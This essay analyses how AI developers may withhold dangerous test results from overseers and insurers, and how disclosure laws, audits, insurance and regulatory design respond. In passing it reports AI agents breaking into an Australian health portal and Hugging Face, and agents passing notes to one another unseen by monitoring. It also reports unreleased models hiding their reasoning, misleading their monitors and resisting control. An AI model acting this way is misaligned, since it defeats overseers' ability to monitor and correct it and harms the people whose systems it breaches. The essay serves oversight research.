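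Anthropic's announcement fits this account. In it, the company said Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations and that Anthropic was working with the government to give other partners access as quickly as possible. The company did not say the government had told it to exclude AISI, and it declined to comment to Politico.

The evidence about OpenAI is weaker. On 22 September it launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that AISI would not get to test the new models, but neither company had confirmed this. Anthropic clearly held back one model, while OpenAI was asked to do the same and may have complied.

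Four days after the Politico report, AISI published an evaluation of Astra, which found that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. This is consistent with the reports of restricted access. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had already told a parliamentary committee that AISI tested Astra before its release in early September. The institute could publish its findings later even if its access had since been restricted. The White House had also asked only that American testers go first. If they finished early enough, AISI could still test a model before its launch, which may be what happened with Astra.

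Astra also shows that developers do not always hide their most dangerous models. OpenAI gave a foreign government institute access to Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for hacking, and the institute then published an unfavourable report.

In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI could once again test leading models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he credited conversations between ministers and technology executives around a summit with King Charles. If Anthropic had been hiding a bad result, diplomacy alone would probably not have restored access. The timing suggests that government policy was the main reason AISI had lost it.

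American policy had interrupted access before. In early June, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiations, but an American export directive ended that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The directive also applied to foreigners on Anthropic's staff. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that the company suspended access for every customer to comply.

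For AISI, the result can still resemble adverse selection. If a government delays the most capable models for security reasons, foreign testers will see fewer dangerous models than exist, even though no developer has hidden anything. Outsiders can't easily check the size of this effect. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when Narayan was asked in January which companies had given AISI access, he replied that the government doesn't give a running commentary on the models being tested. His October announcement named one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but not the rest, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

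### A breach that took three months to become public

On 23 September, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June and gained access to files, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The public learned of the breach about three months after it happened.

That gap could have several causes. OpenAI may have known about the breach and kept quiet. It may have told the Australian government, which then waited to tell the public. Or it may not have known, which is plausible given the company's record that summer. Gioino notes that OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag its agents' actions when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and that the agents had passed notes to one another for months beforehand.

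OpenAI would have been withholding a bad result only in the first case. To tell the cases apart, we would need to know when the company discovered the breach and whom it told, and reporting laws can require companies to disclose this. None of the three cases would be adverse selection in the strict sense, because OpenAI wasn't deciding whether to enter a testing scheme. But a hidden incident can distort an overseer's later decisions. A government deciding in August whether to trust a company's agents might decide differently if it knew what one of them had done in June.

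### Models that stay inside the company

On 24 November the news site Axios published an account of unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, based on more than two dozen sources. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* relays its claims that some models had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them, and that they had become difficult and at times impossible to control during tests. Ta Nea adds that some were far more capable than anything the companies had released.

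According to Ta Nea, the companies were considering keeping the strongest models for internal use, offering them in a limited form to selected users, or no longer training them. They had not made a formal decision. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that some employees wanted to stop training new models altogether, while others thought the problems could be fixed.

If the account is accurate, it is the clearest case of selection among these examples, though developers would be selecting models for release rather than for inspection. Suppose a company has five models with danger levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and releases only the first three. An overseer that tests the released models finds an average danger of 2, while the two it never sees average 4.5. Only the company knows about the difference, from its private tests.

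Unlike an insurance applicant who hides a bad result, a company that holds back a dangerous model may be acting responsibly. Anthropic told Axios that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could delay its releases. Business Today reports that Anthropic had already postponed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. But if overseers' checks begin only at release, a company that cautiously holds back its most dangerous models also keeps overseers from seeing them.

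The evidence for this is weaker than a published evaluation. The sources are anonymous, and people worried enough to speak to a reporter may not be typical of their colleagues. Some of them also worried that executives would put profit before safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*. If those employees are right, the companies may eventually release the models anyway, and outsiders could then test them.

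Outsiders hear about some of the successes of unreleased models. OpenAI's unreleased models generated proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems, and one of Anthropic's reportedly helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. But the public learned about many of the control problems from anonymous employees. That contrast suggests that the companies disclosed results selectively, though they had also published some of their own incidents.

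A model that can reach the internet can harm outsiders even if the company hasn't released it. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and Axios linked unreleased models to the attack on Hugging Face. An overseer that waits for a model's launch may therefore first learn about the model when a victim reports an attack.

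## Insuring AI developers against the harm they may cause

If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital may sue the developer, and the developer may ask its insurer to pay. A government might not examine a model until its launch, but an insurer has to judge the risk before it sells a policy. The insurer therefore has its own reason to ask what the developer's private tests have found.

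### What a policy would pay for

Liability insurance pays what a company owes to people it has harmed, and often its legal costs, up to a limit. Developers need several kinds. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) explains that errors and omissions policies cover lapses in professional services, and directors and officers policies cover claims about how a company's leaders ran it. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that a general liability policy might pay if an AI agent in a physical product injured someone. A few cyber policies might pay if a badly built agent opened a security hole.

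Trout thinks these policies already cover most small losses, but not the largest ones. They almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for each underlying error. If that limit is $5 million and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total. The developer owes the rest, and if it can't pay, the victims bear the loss.

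Errors and omissions policies usually cover claims that people make during the policy period, even if the mistake happened earlier. Suppose a developer discovers in June that its agent has broken into a company's network, and buys a bigger policy in August, before the company notices. The developer is then insuring a loss that has already happened. Insurers can guard against this by refusing to cover anything the developer did before a set date, called the retroactive date.

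### Where a private test result comes in

A developer whose tests show that its new model is good at hacking has more reason to buy cover for hacking claims, choose a high limit and say little about the tests on its application. Suppose an insurer charges 2 cents per dollar of cover because it thinks a claim for the full amount has a 2 per cent chance. A developer whose tests suggest a 5 per cent chance can expect 5 cents back for every 2 it pays, so it wants the highest limit the insurer will sell. It may also buy policies from several insurers, so each insurer can infer little about the developer's risk from the size of the policy it sells.

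The law limits what a developer can keep from its insurer. In many American states, an applicant must answer the insurer's questions honestly but need not volunteer anything else. The Huntington carriers could stay silent because nobody had asked them about the gene. Businesses often face a stricter rule and must disclose *material facts* without being asked. Under Britain's Insurance Act 2015, a business must disclose anything it knows or ought to know that would influence whether, or on what terms, a prudent insurer would take the risk. Alternatively, it can disclose enough to show the insurer that it should ask more. California's Insurance Code also requires each side to share material facts that the other has no means of finding out.

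A test showing that a model can break into company networks would probably count as material. Help Net Security reports that underwriters, who decide whether to accept a risk and at what price, now ask for evaluation results. But one ambiguous score among hundreds might not count as material. The duty to disclose also doesn't require a company to run more tests.

The British penalty depends on why the business stayed silent. If it did so deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can refuse every claim and keep the premium. Otherwise, the law puts the insurer roughly where it would have been if it had known the facts. For example, if the insurer would have charged $20 million instead of $10 million, it can pay half the claim.

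Unlike the overseers in the disclosure models, an insurer can investigate after a loss. Suppose hiding a result saves a developer $10 million in premiums, and the developer expects a 5 per cent chance of a $500 million claim, so the cover is worth $25 million to it on average. If the insurer would refuse the claim on finding the hidden result, hiding it is profitable on average only when the chance of discovery after a claim is below 40 per cent. Lawsuits often force companies to hand over internal documents, so the chance may well be higher.

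A developer's statements to its insurer can also cause it trouble later. David Halbreich, a lawyer specialising in insurance recovery, described to Help Net Security how statements in an application can become warranties, promises whose breach gives the insurer grounds to deny a claim. A company that wrote "we test every model for hacking ability before release" might lose its cover by skipping one test. The venture capitalist David Sacks, a member of a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse to protect executives because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally. That might encourage executives to fix such problems, but also to keep them out of writing.

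Refusing a claim punishes the developer but can leave its victims unpaid. Laws on compulsory motor insurance often make the insurer pay the victim first and then let it recover the money from the driver. Under a similar rule for AI, an insurer couldn't rely on recovering $10 billion from a bankrupt developer.

### The cover developers can buy in 2026

The biggest AI companies have standard business insurance, but it is small compared with their possible losses. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, reports that specialist insurers put the companies' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays at most $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells that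 much.

Lewin-Smith has a commercial interest in selling insurance, but Anthropic gave investors a similar warning when it filed to list its shares. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company said that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any "single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," to cover.

OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) noted that sources disagreed about the figure.

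Large developers also insure themselves, at least in part, since they have to pay whatever their policies don't. According to the same Financial Times report, OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money for claims and discussed creating a *captive*, an insurance company that a business owns to cover its own risks. Reuters could not verify this, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for older internet risks. The Financial Times also reported that Anthropic was using some of its own funds to cover possible settlements.

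Other insurers are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI this year. Hunton's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 such exclusions in insurers' filings for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions they file. aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American had all asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions.

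Special AI policies have gaps too. Hunton, a law firm, notes that some cover only a named model used for a stated purpose, which doesn't suit a developer that releases several models a year. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which describes most large AI models.

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that insurers were accepting some AI risks and rejecting others. Some insurers publicly offered cover for declining model performance, for example, and others for false answers or deepfakes. The comparison relies on public descriptions, including marketing material, so it doesn't show which claims insurers would pay.

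Hendren found that insurers refuse groups whose members know too much about their own risk, and AI exclusions could have the same cause. But the risk of many customers claiming together is a simpler reason for insurers to be wary, and it would remain even if developers published every test result. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a fault in a widely used model that led to thousands of claims at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026).

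None of this evidence shows that riskier developers buy more cover. It describes what insurers sell and exclude, but doesn't match any developer's policy limits to its test results or later claims. A positive-correlation test would also have little data, because there are few leading developers and very large claims are rare. If the biggest developers already want more cover than they can get, their limits reflect insurers' caution more than the developers' private information.

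### Trout's case for compulsory insurance

Cristian Trout has argued that the law should make leading developers insure against catastrophes. He was an independent researcher when he wrote *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024). By December 2025 he worked for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents and has developed a safety standard for them, according to Fortune (2025). His employer could gain from a law that increased demand for AI insurance, although he says it did not fund his 2025 research.

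The 2024 paper proposes liability rules modeled on those for American nuclear power. Only the developer would be liable for catastrophes its model caused and for events that could easily have become catastrophes, whether or not it had been careless. The law would cap this liability and require the developer to carry insurance.

Trout's first reason is that developers can't pay for the largest losses. Suppose a developer with $4 billion in assets has a 6 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $600 million a year, but the developer can lose only its $4 billion, so its own expected loss is $240 million. It has too little reason to spend money on safety, and it wouldn't pay $600 million for full cover. A very risky developer may therefore stay out of a voluntary insurance market, which is the opposite of adverse selection.

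In 2025 Trout checked how far this applied to the leading companies. He estimated that commercial insurers could cover one company for at most about $20 billion. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive a claim of that size and smaller start-ups probably couldn't, but he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic could now pay a $20 billion claim. It had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to list its shares, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, though it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. Insurance adds little to the richest developers' ability to pay, because they can cover what insurers would cover, and a much larger loss would exceed the insurance as well. Trout suggests that governments would have to help with risks that the market cannot cover.

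His 2025 article therefore gives more weight to other problems. Developers are racing for customers, and a company that pays for safety research shares the benefits with its rivals. An accident at one company would damage the reputation of them all. The founders who take the biggest risks may also be those who most underestimate them. A premium would turn a distant, uncertain loss into a yearly bill.

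Trout favours a mandate that covers only catastrophes and leaves routine claims to the ordinary market. He wants it to encourage a specialised insurer, ideally a *mutual*, which its customers own and whose losses they share. The mandate would also bar *pure captives*, which insure only their owners. Otherwise, a developer could meet the requirement by paying premiums to an insurer it owns, without any outsider judging its risk.

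### The lesson of cyber insurance

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) draws on the history of cyber insurance to argue that holding developers responsible for harm may not be the best way to make AI safer. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) discusses a California law that instead requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards.

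Their objection concerns what insurers do in practice. Trout's own article lists failures that Schwarcz and another critic, Kenneth Abraham, had described in earlier work on insurance generally. Insurers have set prices too low to win customers and failed to work together. Some have even encouraged customers to comply only superficially or to hide information to avoid liability. Encouraging customers to hide information is the most serious failure here, because an insurer that helps a developer keep bad test results out of court also helps keep them from everyone else.

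In his reply, published by the Institute for Law & AI, Trout leaves open whether insurers will spread good practice or merely shield their customers through legal manoeuvres. In his 2024 paper, he argues that catastrophe insurance would avoid many of the usual failures. Insurers would have to pool their funds to cover such large losses, so they wouldn't compete on price, and a single insurer would gain from any safety research it paid for. This addresses the concern about price competition better than the one about secrecy, since a single insurer would still save money if its customers won their lawsuits.

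Trout and his co-authors accept in their 2026 paper that past claims are a poor guide to a technology changing as fast as AI. They propose using evaluation scores to set prices, much as cyber insurers use the results of simulated attacks. Insurers would then depend on the results that developers have most reason to report selectively.

### Three developers under a mandate

Trout's 2024 paper also says that compulsory insurance "eliminates adverse selection". Suppose only three companies, A, B and C, build the most capable models. Each company could cause a loss of $10 billion and has enough money to pay for it, and each knows its own risk from private tests. Each would pay up to 1.2 times its expected loss for insurance. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars a year.

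| Developer | Chance of the loss | Expected loss | Most it would pay | Premium if the insurer sees results | Premium under a mandate with hidden results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 100 | 120 | 100 | 300 |
| B | 2% | 200 | 240 | 200 | 300 |
| C | 6% | 600 | 720 | 600 | 300 |

In a voluntary market with hidden results, the insurer would start by charging the average cost of 300. A and B would refuse to buy, and the price would rise to 600 for C alone. A mandate keeps all three in the pool, so Trout is right that it stops safer developers from leaving.

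But the price still doesn't match any company's expected loss. A pays three times its expected loss and C pays half, so the two safer companies subsidize the most dangerous one by 300 a year. C can use that money to cut its prices or train its next model.

The hidden results also weaken C's reason to become safer. Suppose C could reduce its risk from 6 to 2 per cent by spending 250 a year on safeguards. If the insurer could see the improvement, C's premium would fall by 400, leaving C 150 a year better off. If it can't, the premium stays at 300 and C saves nothing. The mandate worsens this moral hazard for C, because without insurance C would bear the whole loss itself.

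Adverse selection can return in any cover that remains optional. Suppose the insurer offers another $5 billion of cover for the same event at the average rate of 3 cents per dollar. A and B decline because it costs more than they are willing to pay. C pays $150 million for cover with an expected payout of $300 million. A mandate would prevent this only if it set a maximum amount of cover as well as a minimum.

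With only three customers, the insurer's mistakes may not average out either. Suppose the true average risk is 3 per cent, and the insurer's estimate for each customer is typically wrong by 2 percentage points, with errors as likely to be too high as too low. The average estimate would typically be wrong by about 1.2 points across three customers, compared with 0.04 points across 3,000. If developers hide bad results more often than good ones, the insurer will also tend to underestimate the risk, and even a large pool wouldn't correct that.

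The insurer would also learn slowly from claims. If it thought C's risk was 2 per cent when it was actually 6, it would collect 500 a year from the three companies when it needed 900. If the companies' accidents are unrelated, there is a 40 per cent chance that ten years would pass without a loss. That chance would be 60 per cent if the insurer's estimate were right, so ten years without a loss would be only weak evidence that it was. A single loss would equal 20 years of premiums.

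The insurer therefore needs to see the companies' test results or inspect the companies, as well as insure them all. Nuclear power offers one model. Trout's 2024 paper describes how the American nuclear operators' mutual insurer requires its members to join an industry body that inspects their plants. In one case, after a company failed to heed the body's warnings, the body shared them with the company's board and the nuclear regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

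Members of an AI mutual would also have reason to inspect one another, because they would pay for one another's accidents. A would save 200 a year if the mutual discovered C's true risk and charged each company accordingly. But C would have to open its models to inspectors who answered partly to its competitors. Many nuclear operators sold electricity in separate areas, while the leading AI developers compete for the same customers.

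## How overseers can obtain or replace private results

An insurer can refuse to cover a developer that won't show its test results. A government can order the developer to report them, send someone to check them, or make hiding them too expensive. Three American states and the European Union now have reporting laws for the most advanced AI models, and Illinois will also require audits. Economists have also proposed letting developers choose between sets of rules, so that their choices reveal their risk.

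### What the reporting laws require

California passed the first of the American laws. Its governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but a year later he signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives SB 53's starting date as 1 January 2026. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

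The law deals with *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

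When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it made under its own safety framework. The summaries must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

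The law therefore covers internal models, but the public doesn't see those results, because a developer must publish a report only when it makes a model available to a third party for use. Releasing a model to a few approved partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, appears to count.

New York's law is the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois's is the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical. The main differences follow.

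| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits |
| Who receives the confidential summaries | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency |
| Time limit for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
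| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's starting date comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Earlier drafts of the state's law included outside audits and whistleblower protection, but the final version left both out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

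In the European Union, developers report directly to regulators instead of the public, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The EU's code of practice is voluntary, because a developer can show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. But the Act gives the European Commission a power that California's law doesn't give its emergency office. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can request information, ask for access to a model and order a recall, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A regulator with access to the model can check a developer's summary by repeating the test.

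The EU rules do less about internal models. The AI Act's duties apply to models that companies place on the European market, so they may not cover a model used only for internal work.

### Incidents that fall outside the definitions

The three states require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define narrowly. Three of the four kinds involve actual harm: death or injury from the theft of a model or tampering with it, death or injury from a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

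California's SB 53 was already in force when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June 2026. Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damage close to $1 billion, so the state would probably have been entitled to a report only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the EU's duty to report incidents has important limits too. It cites the Australian breach and a May incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, as examples of the risk of under-reporting. It also notes that EU regulators can share what they learn with their American counterparts, so a good European report could partly make up for a missing American one.

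The time limits may never start for a company with poor monitoring. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and the 72 hours in New York and Illinois start when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. OpenAI, for example, failed to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

### Why a duty to report needs a duty to test

A firm that must disclose whatever it finds may prefer not to test, so a reporting law works best alongside a duty to test. SB 53 creates such a duty only indirectly, by requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess dangerous capabilities. The law doesn't specify which tests to run, how often to run them, or how much effort to put into them.

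Suppose one developer promises in its framework to test its internal models every month, and another promises one test before each release. If each releases one model a year, the first has at least twelve results to report and the second has one. The first also has twelve chances a year to break the law, because failing to follow its own framework can bring a penalty. The more careful company therefore faces more legal risk, and a lawyer might advise it to promise less.

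Publication partly counters this, because customers, journalists and rivals can see a weak framework. A company that makes a material change to its framework must also publish its reasons within 30 days. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban makes published results harder to fake, but doesn't increase the number of tests.

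The EU comes closer to a duty to test. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Developers that sign the code commit to estimating how likely and severe each major risk is, which is hard to do without evidence.

An overseer could also set a minimum effort for each test. A model that succeeds at a network attack 30 per cent of the time, as Mythos may have done, has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Requiring developers to make ten attempts and report them all would make it harder for them to stop after a failure that makes the model look safe. But any fixed list of tests goes out of date, and developers may prepare their models for the listed tests while neglecting other dangers.

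### Independent audits

Illinois's governor signed the state's law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws because it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. This duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

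The auditor can ask for everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, so it can compare a published summary with the full results. Suppose a developer ran 40 tests and misreported one. An auditor who checks ten at random has a 25 per cent chance of picking it. If the developer misreported four, the auditor has a 70 per cent chance of picking at least one of them.

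This works only if the list of tests is complete, because an auditor can't pick a test that the developer left off. Records of computing use might reveal some missing tests, since a large evaluation takes a lot of computing power.

The audit covers whether the developer complied with the law, not how dangerous its models are. A company that promised very little and kept its promises could pass. An annual audit may also come months after a model's release.

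The state sees less than the auditor does. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may forbid notes and copies. The developer then sends the state a redacted report, and the Attorney General can't demand to see the parts it was allowed to remove. If the auditor missed something or was too lenient, officials would have little evidence to check the audit against.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

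The developer chooses and pays its auditor. The Illinois General Assembly tried to limit this conflict of interest by banning financial ties between the two and any payment that depends on the audit's results. But the auditor will probably want to be hired again next year. If the contract brings a profit of $2 million a year and would otherwise last ten years, a harsh report that halves the chance of keeping it costs the auditor about $10 million in expected profit.

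In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a different way of choosing, paying and checking the auditors who measure factories' pollution. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked their work with repeat measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

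Illinois could likewise assign auditors itself and pay them from a fund that developers contribute to. It already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering the law. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, though, because few firms have the skills to audit an AI developer, and some of those firms may also do other work for developers.

The EU's code also requires outside tests of the models themselves, which are different from compliance audits. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can skip these tests if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The safety comparison depends partly on benchmark scores, so a developer that tests its model lightly might make it look as safe as the earlier one when it isn't. And if qualified evaluators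 are scarce, the most unusual models may be the least likely to get an outside test.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Overseers could go further and place evaluators inside a developer, with continuing access to its models and records. These *embedded evaluators* wouldn't have to fit their work into a few days before a launch. They could test unfinished and internal models, repeat the developer's own experiments and see which results it left out.

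The access overseers need depends on what they must check. To verify that a published score is genuine, an evaluator needs the full test records and the same version of the model. To judge whether a low score means that the model is safe, she also needs the fullest access that Charnock and colleagues propose, and enough computing power to try hard to raise the score. To find hidden tests, she must be able to search the company's records and speak to staff without a manager present.

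But an evaluator who sees everything and can't tell anyone outside the company is of little use to an overseer. The agreement has to specify whom she can warn, how quickly, and whether the company can end her access after bad news. She may also grow sympathetic to the people she works with every day, or hope for a job at the company. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce this risk, but they would also carry trade secrets from one competitor to another. A government could employ the evaluators itself, as the American nuclear regulator does with the inspectors it stations at power plants.

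### Letting developers choose their own rules

Insurers can separate high-risk and low-risk customers by offering policies that appeal to each group. In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a 2026 newspaper article, the Harvard economist Fryer suggests that governments could regulate AI in a similar way. Fryer argues that regulators often can't observe a company's true costs, motives or daily behaviour, and that the company takes advantage of this.

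A summary on the website aritang describes his proposal as having two tracks. On track A, a company faces lighter rules but opens itself fully to a certified auditor. On track B, it need not show anyone its results, but it is strictly liable for harm, with penalties set to match the full cost to society.

Suppose a safe developer has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and a risky one has a 20 per cent chance. On track B, the safe developer can expect to pay $20 million a year and the risky one $200 million. On track A, opening up to the auditor costs either of them $10 million in staff time and lost secrecy. If the auditor reports a serious danger, the developer must also pay $300 million in penalties and delays. The auditor reports a serious danger at 80 per cent of risky developers and, by mistake, at 1 per cent of safe ones.

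| Expected yearly cost, $ million | Track A: open to the auditor | Track B: liable for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 10 + 1% × 300 = 13 | 20 |
| Risky developer | 10 + 80% × 300 = 250 | 200 |

The safe developer chooses A and the risky one chooses B, so the overseer learns which is which without seeing any of the risky developer's test results.

Two incentive constraints have to hold for this to work. Let K be the cost of a bad audit, d the chance that the auditor detects a risky company, and f the chance of a false alarm about a safe one. In millions of dollars, the conditions are

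10 + fK ≤ 20, so the safe developer prefers A

10 + dK ≥ 200, so the risky developer prefers B

K must therefore be at least 190/d but no more than 10/f. Such a K exists only if d is at least 19 times f. If the auditor detects half of the risky companies and wrongly accuses 5 per cent of the safe ones, no penalty can separate them, because any penalty large enough to keep the risky company out of track A would also drive out the safe one.

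Auditing methods for AI are still young, and it would be hard to show that any auditor was this accurate. A low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation could reflect weak elicitation, which would reduce d. A company may also not know its own type, a problem the summary mentions for start-ups.

Track B works only if companies can pay for the harm they cause. If the same two developers could each pay at most $500 million, track B would cost the safe developer only $10 million a year on average. The safe developer would then prefer B to A, and neither would choose the audit.

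The overseer may also be tempted to inspect any company that chooses track B, because that choice reveals that the company is risky. If the overseer did, and the inspections cost the company $60 million a year, track B would cost the company $260 million and it would choose A instead. The menu therefore reveals a company's type only if the overseer promises not to inspect those that choose B. That promise is hard to defend when the danger is a catastrophe, because the companies most likely to cause one would not be inspected.

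### Taxes on harm, and why private beliefs defeat them

Economists often recommend a tax equal to the harm a product causes others, so that its maker takes the harm into account. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) examined whether such a tax would work when developers are more optimistic about their products than the rest of society.

A tax on harm that has already happened doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a product would earn its developer $100 million. Society expects it to cause $150 million of harm, but the developer expects only $40 million. The developer then expects to pay only $40 million in tax, so it releases the product, even though society expects to lose more than it gains.

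A tax set in advance, based on the harm society expects, would stop that release. But the tax runs into difficulty earlier, when the developer decides how many people to include in a limited trial. A larger trial is more likely to reveal whether the product is harmful, but it exposes more people to any harm.

As an illustration, suppose that a trial with m thousand users has a chance of √(m/100) of giving a clear answer. A clear answer is worth 100 to society, and the harm costs 1 for every thousand users. Society does best when

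100 × √(m/100) − m

is as large as possible, which happens at 25,000 users. A cautious developer that also values the answer at 100, and pays a tax of 1 per thousand users, would choose the same number.

An optimistic developer thinks the trial will probably clear its product for sale, so it values the answer at 160. At the same tax, it would run the trial on 64,000 users. The regulator could reduce that number to 25,000 by raising the tax to 1.6, but the cautious developer would then cut its trial to about 10,000. The regulator needs a different tax for each developer, but it can't tell them apart. If it asked, the optimist would claim to be cautious and pay the lower tax. Guerreiro and his co-authors conclude that developers would pretend to be more pessimistic than they are.

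The proposed solution is to regulate the trial directly. The regulator either approves a product at once or limits its release to a trial of a set size. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to allow a full release or withdraw the product. In the example, it would cap trials at 25,000 users and charge no tax. Both developers would then want at least that many users, so both would run trials of that size, and the regulator wouldn't need to know what either believed. In the model, this policy gives the best possible outcome for society even if a developer couldn't pay for all the harm it caused.

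The comparison is somewhat unfair to taxes, because the main result covers only a fixed charge per user. According to the paper, a more complicated tax could do as well as direct regulation, for example by confiscating a developer's revenue unless the developer chose the right trial size.

A bigger limitation in applying the model to AI developers is that it assumes everyone sees the trial's results. The developer's private information in the model is an opinion about the risk, not a test result it can hide. The model is therefore a good argument for compulsory testing before release, but it does not show how the regulator can get an honest report of the results.

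### When hiding a result pays

Suppose that hiding a bad result gains a developer g, the overseer discovers it with probability p, and the penalty is F. The developer expects to gain g and lose pF, so it has a financial reason to report the result only if

pF > g

If the overseer finds hidden results only through audits, p is the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the audit finds the result.

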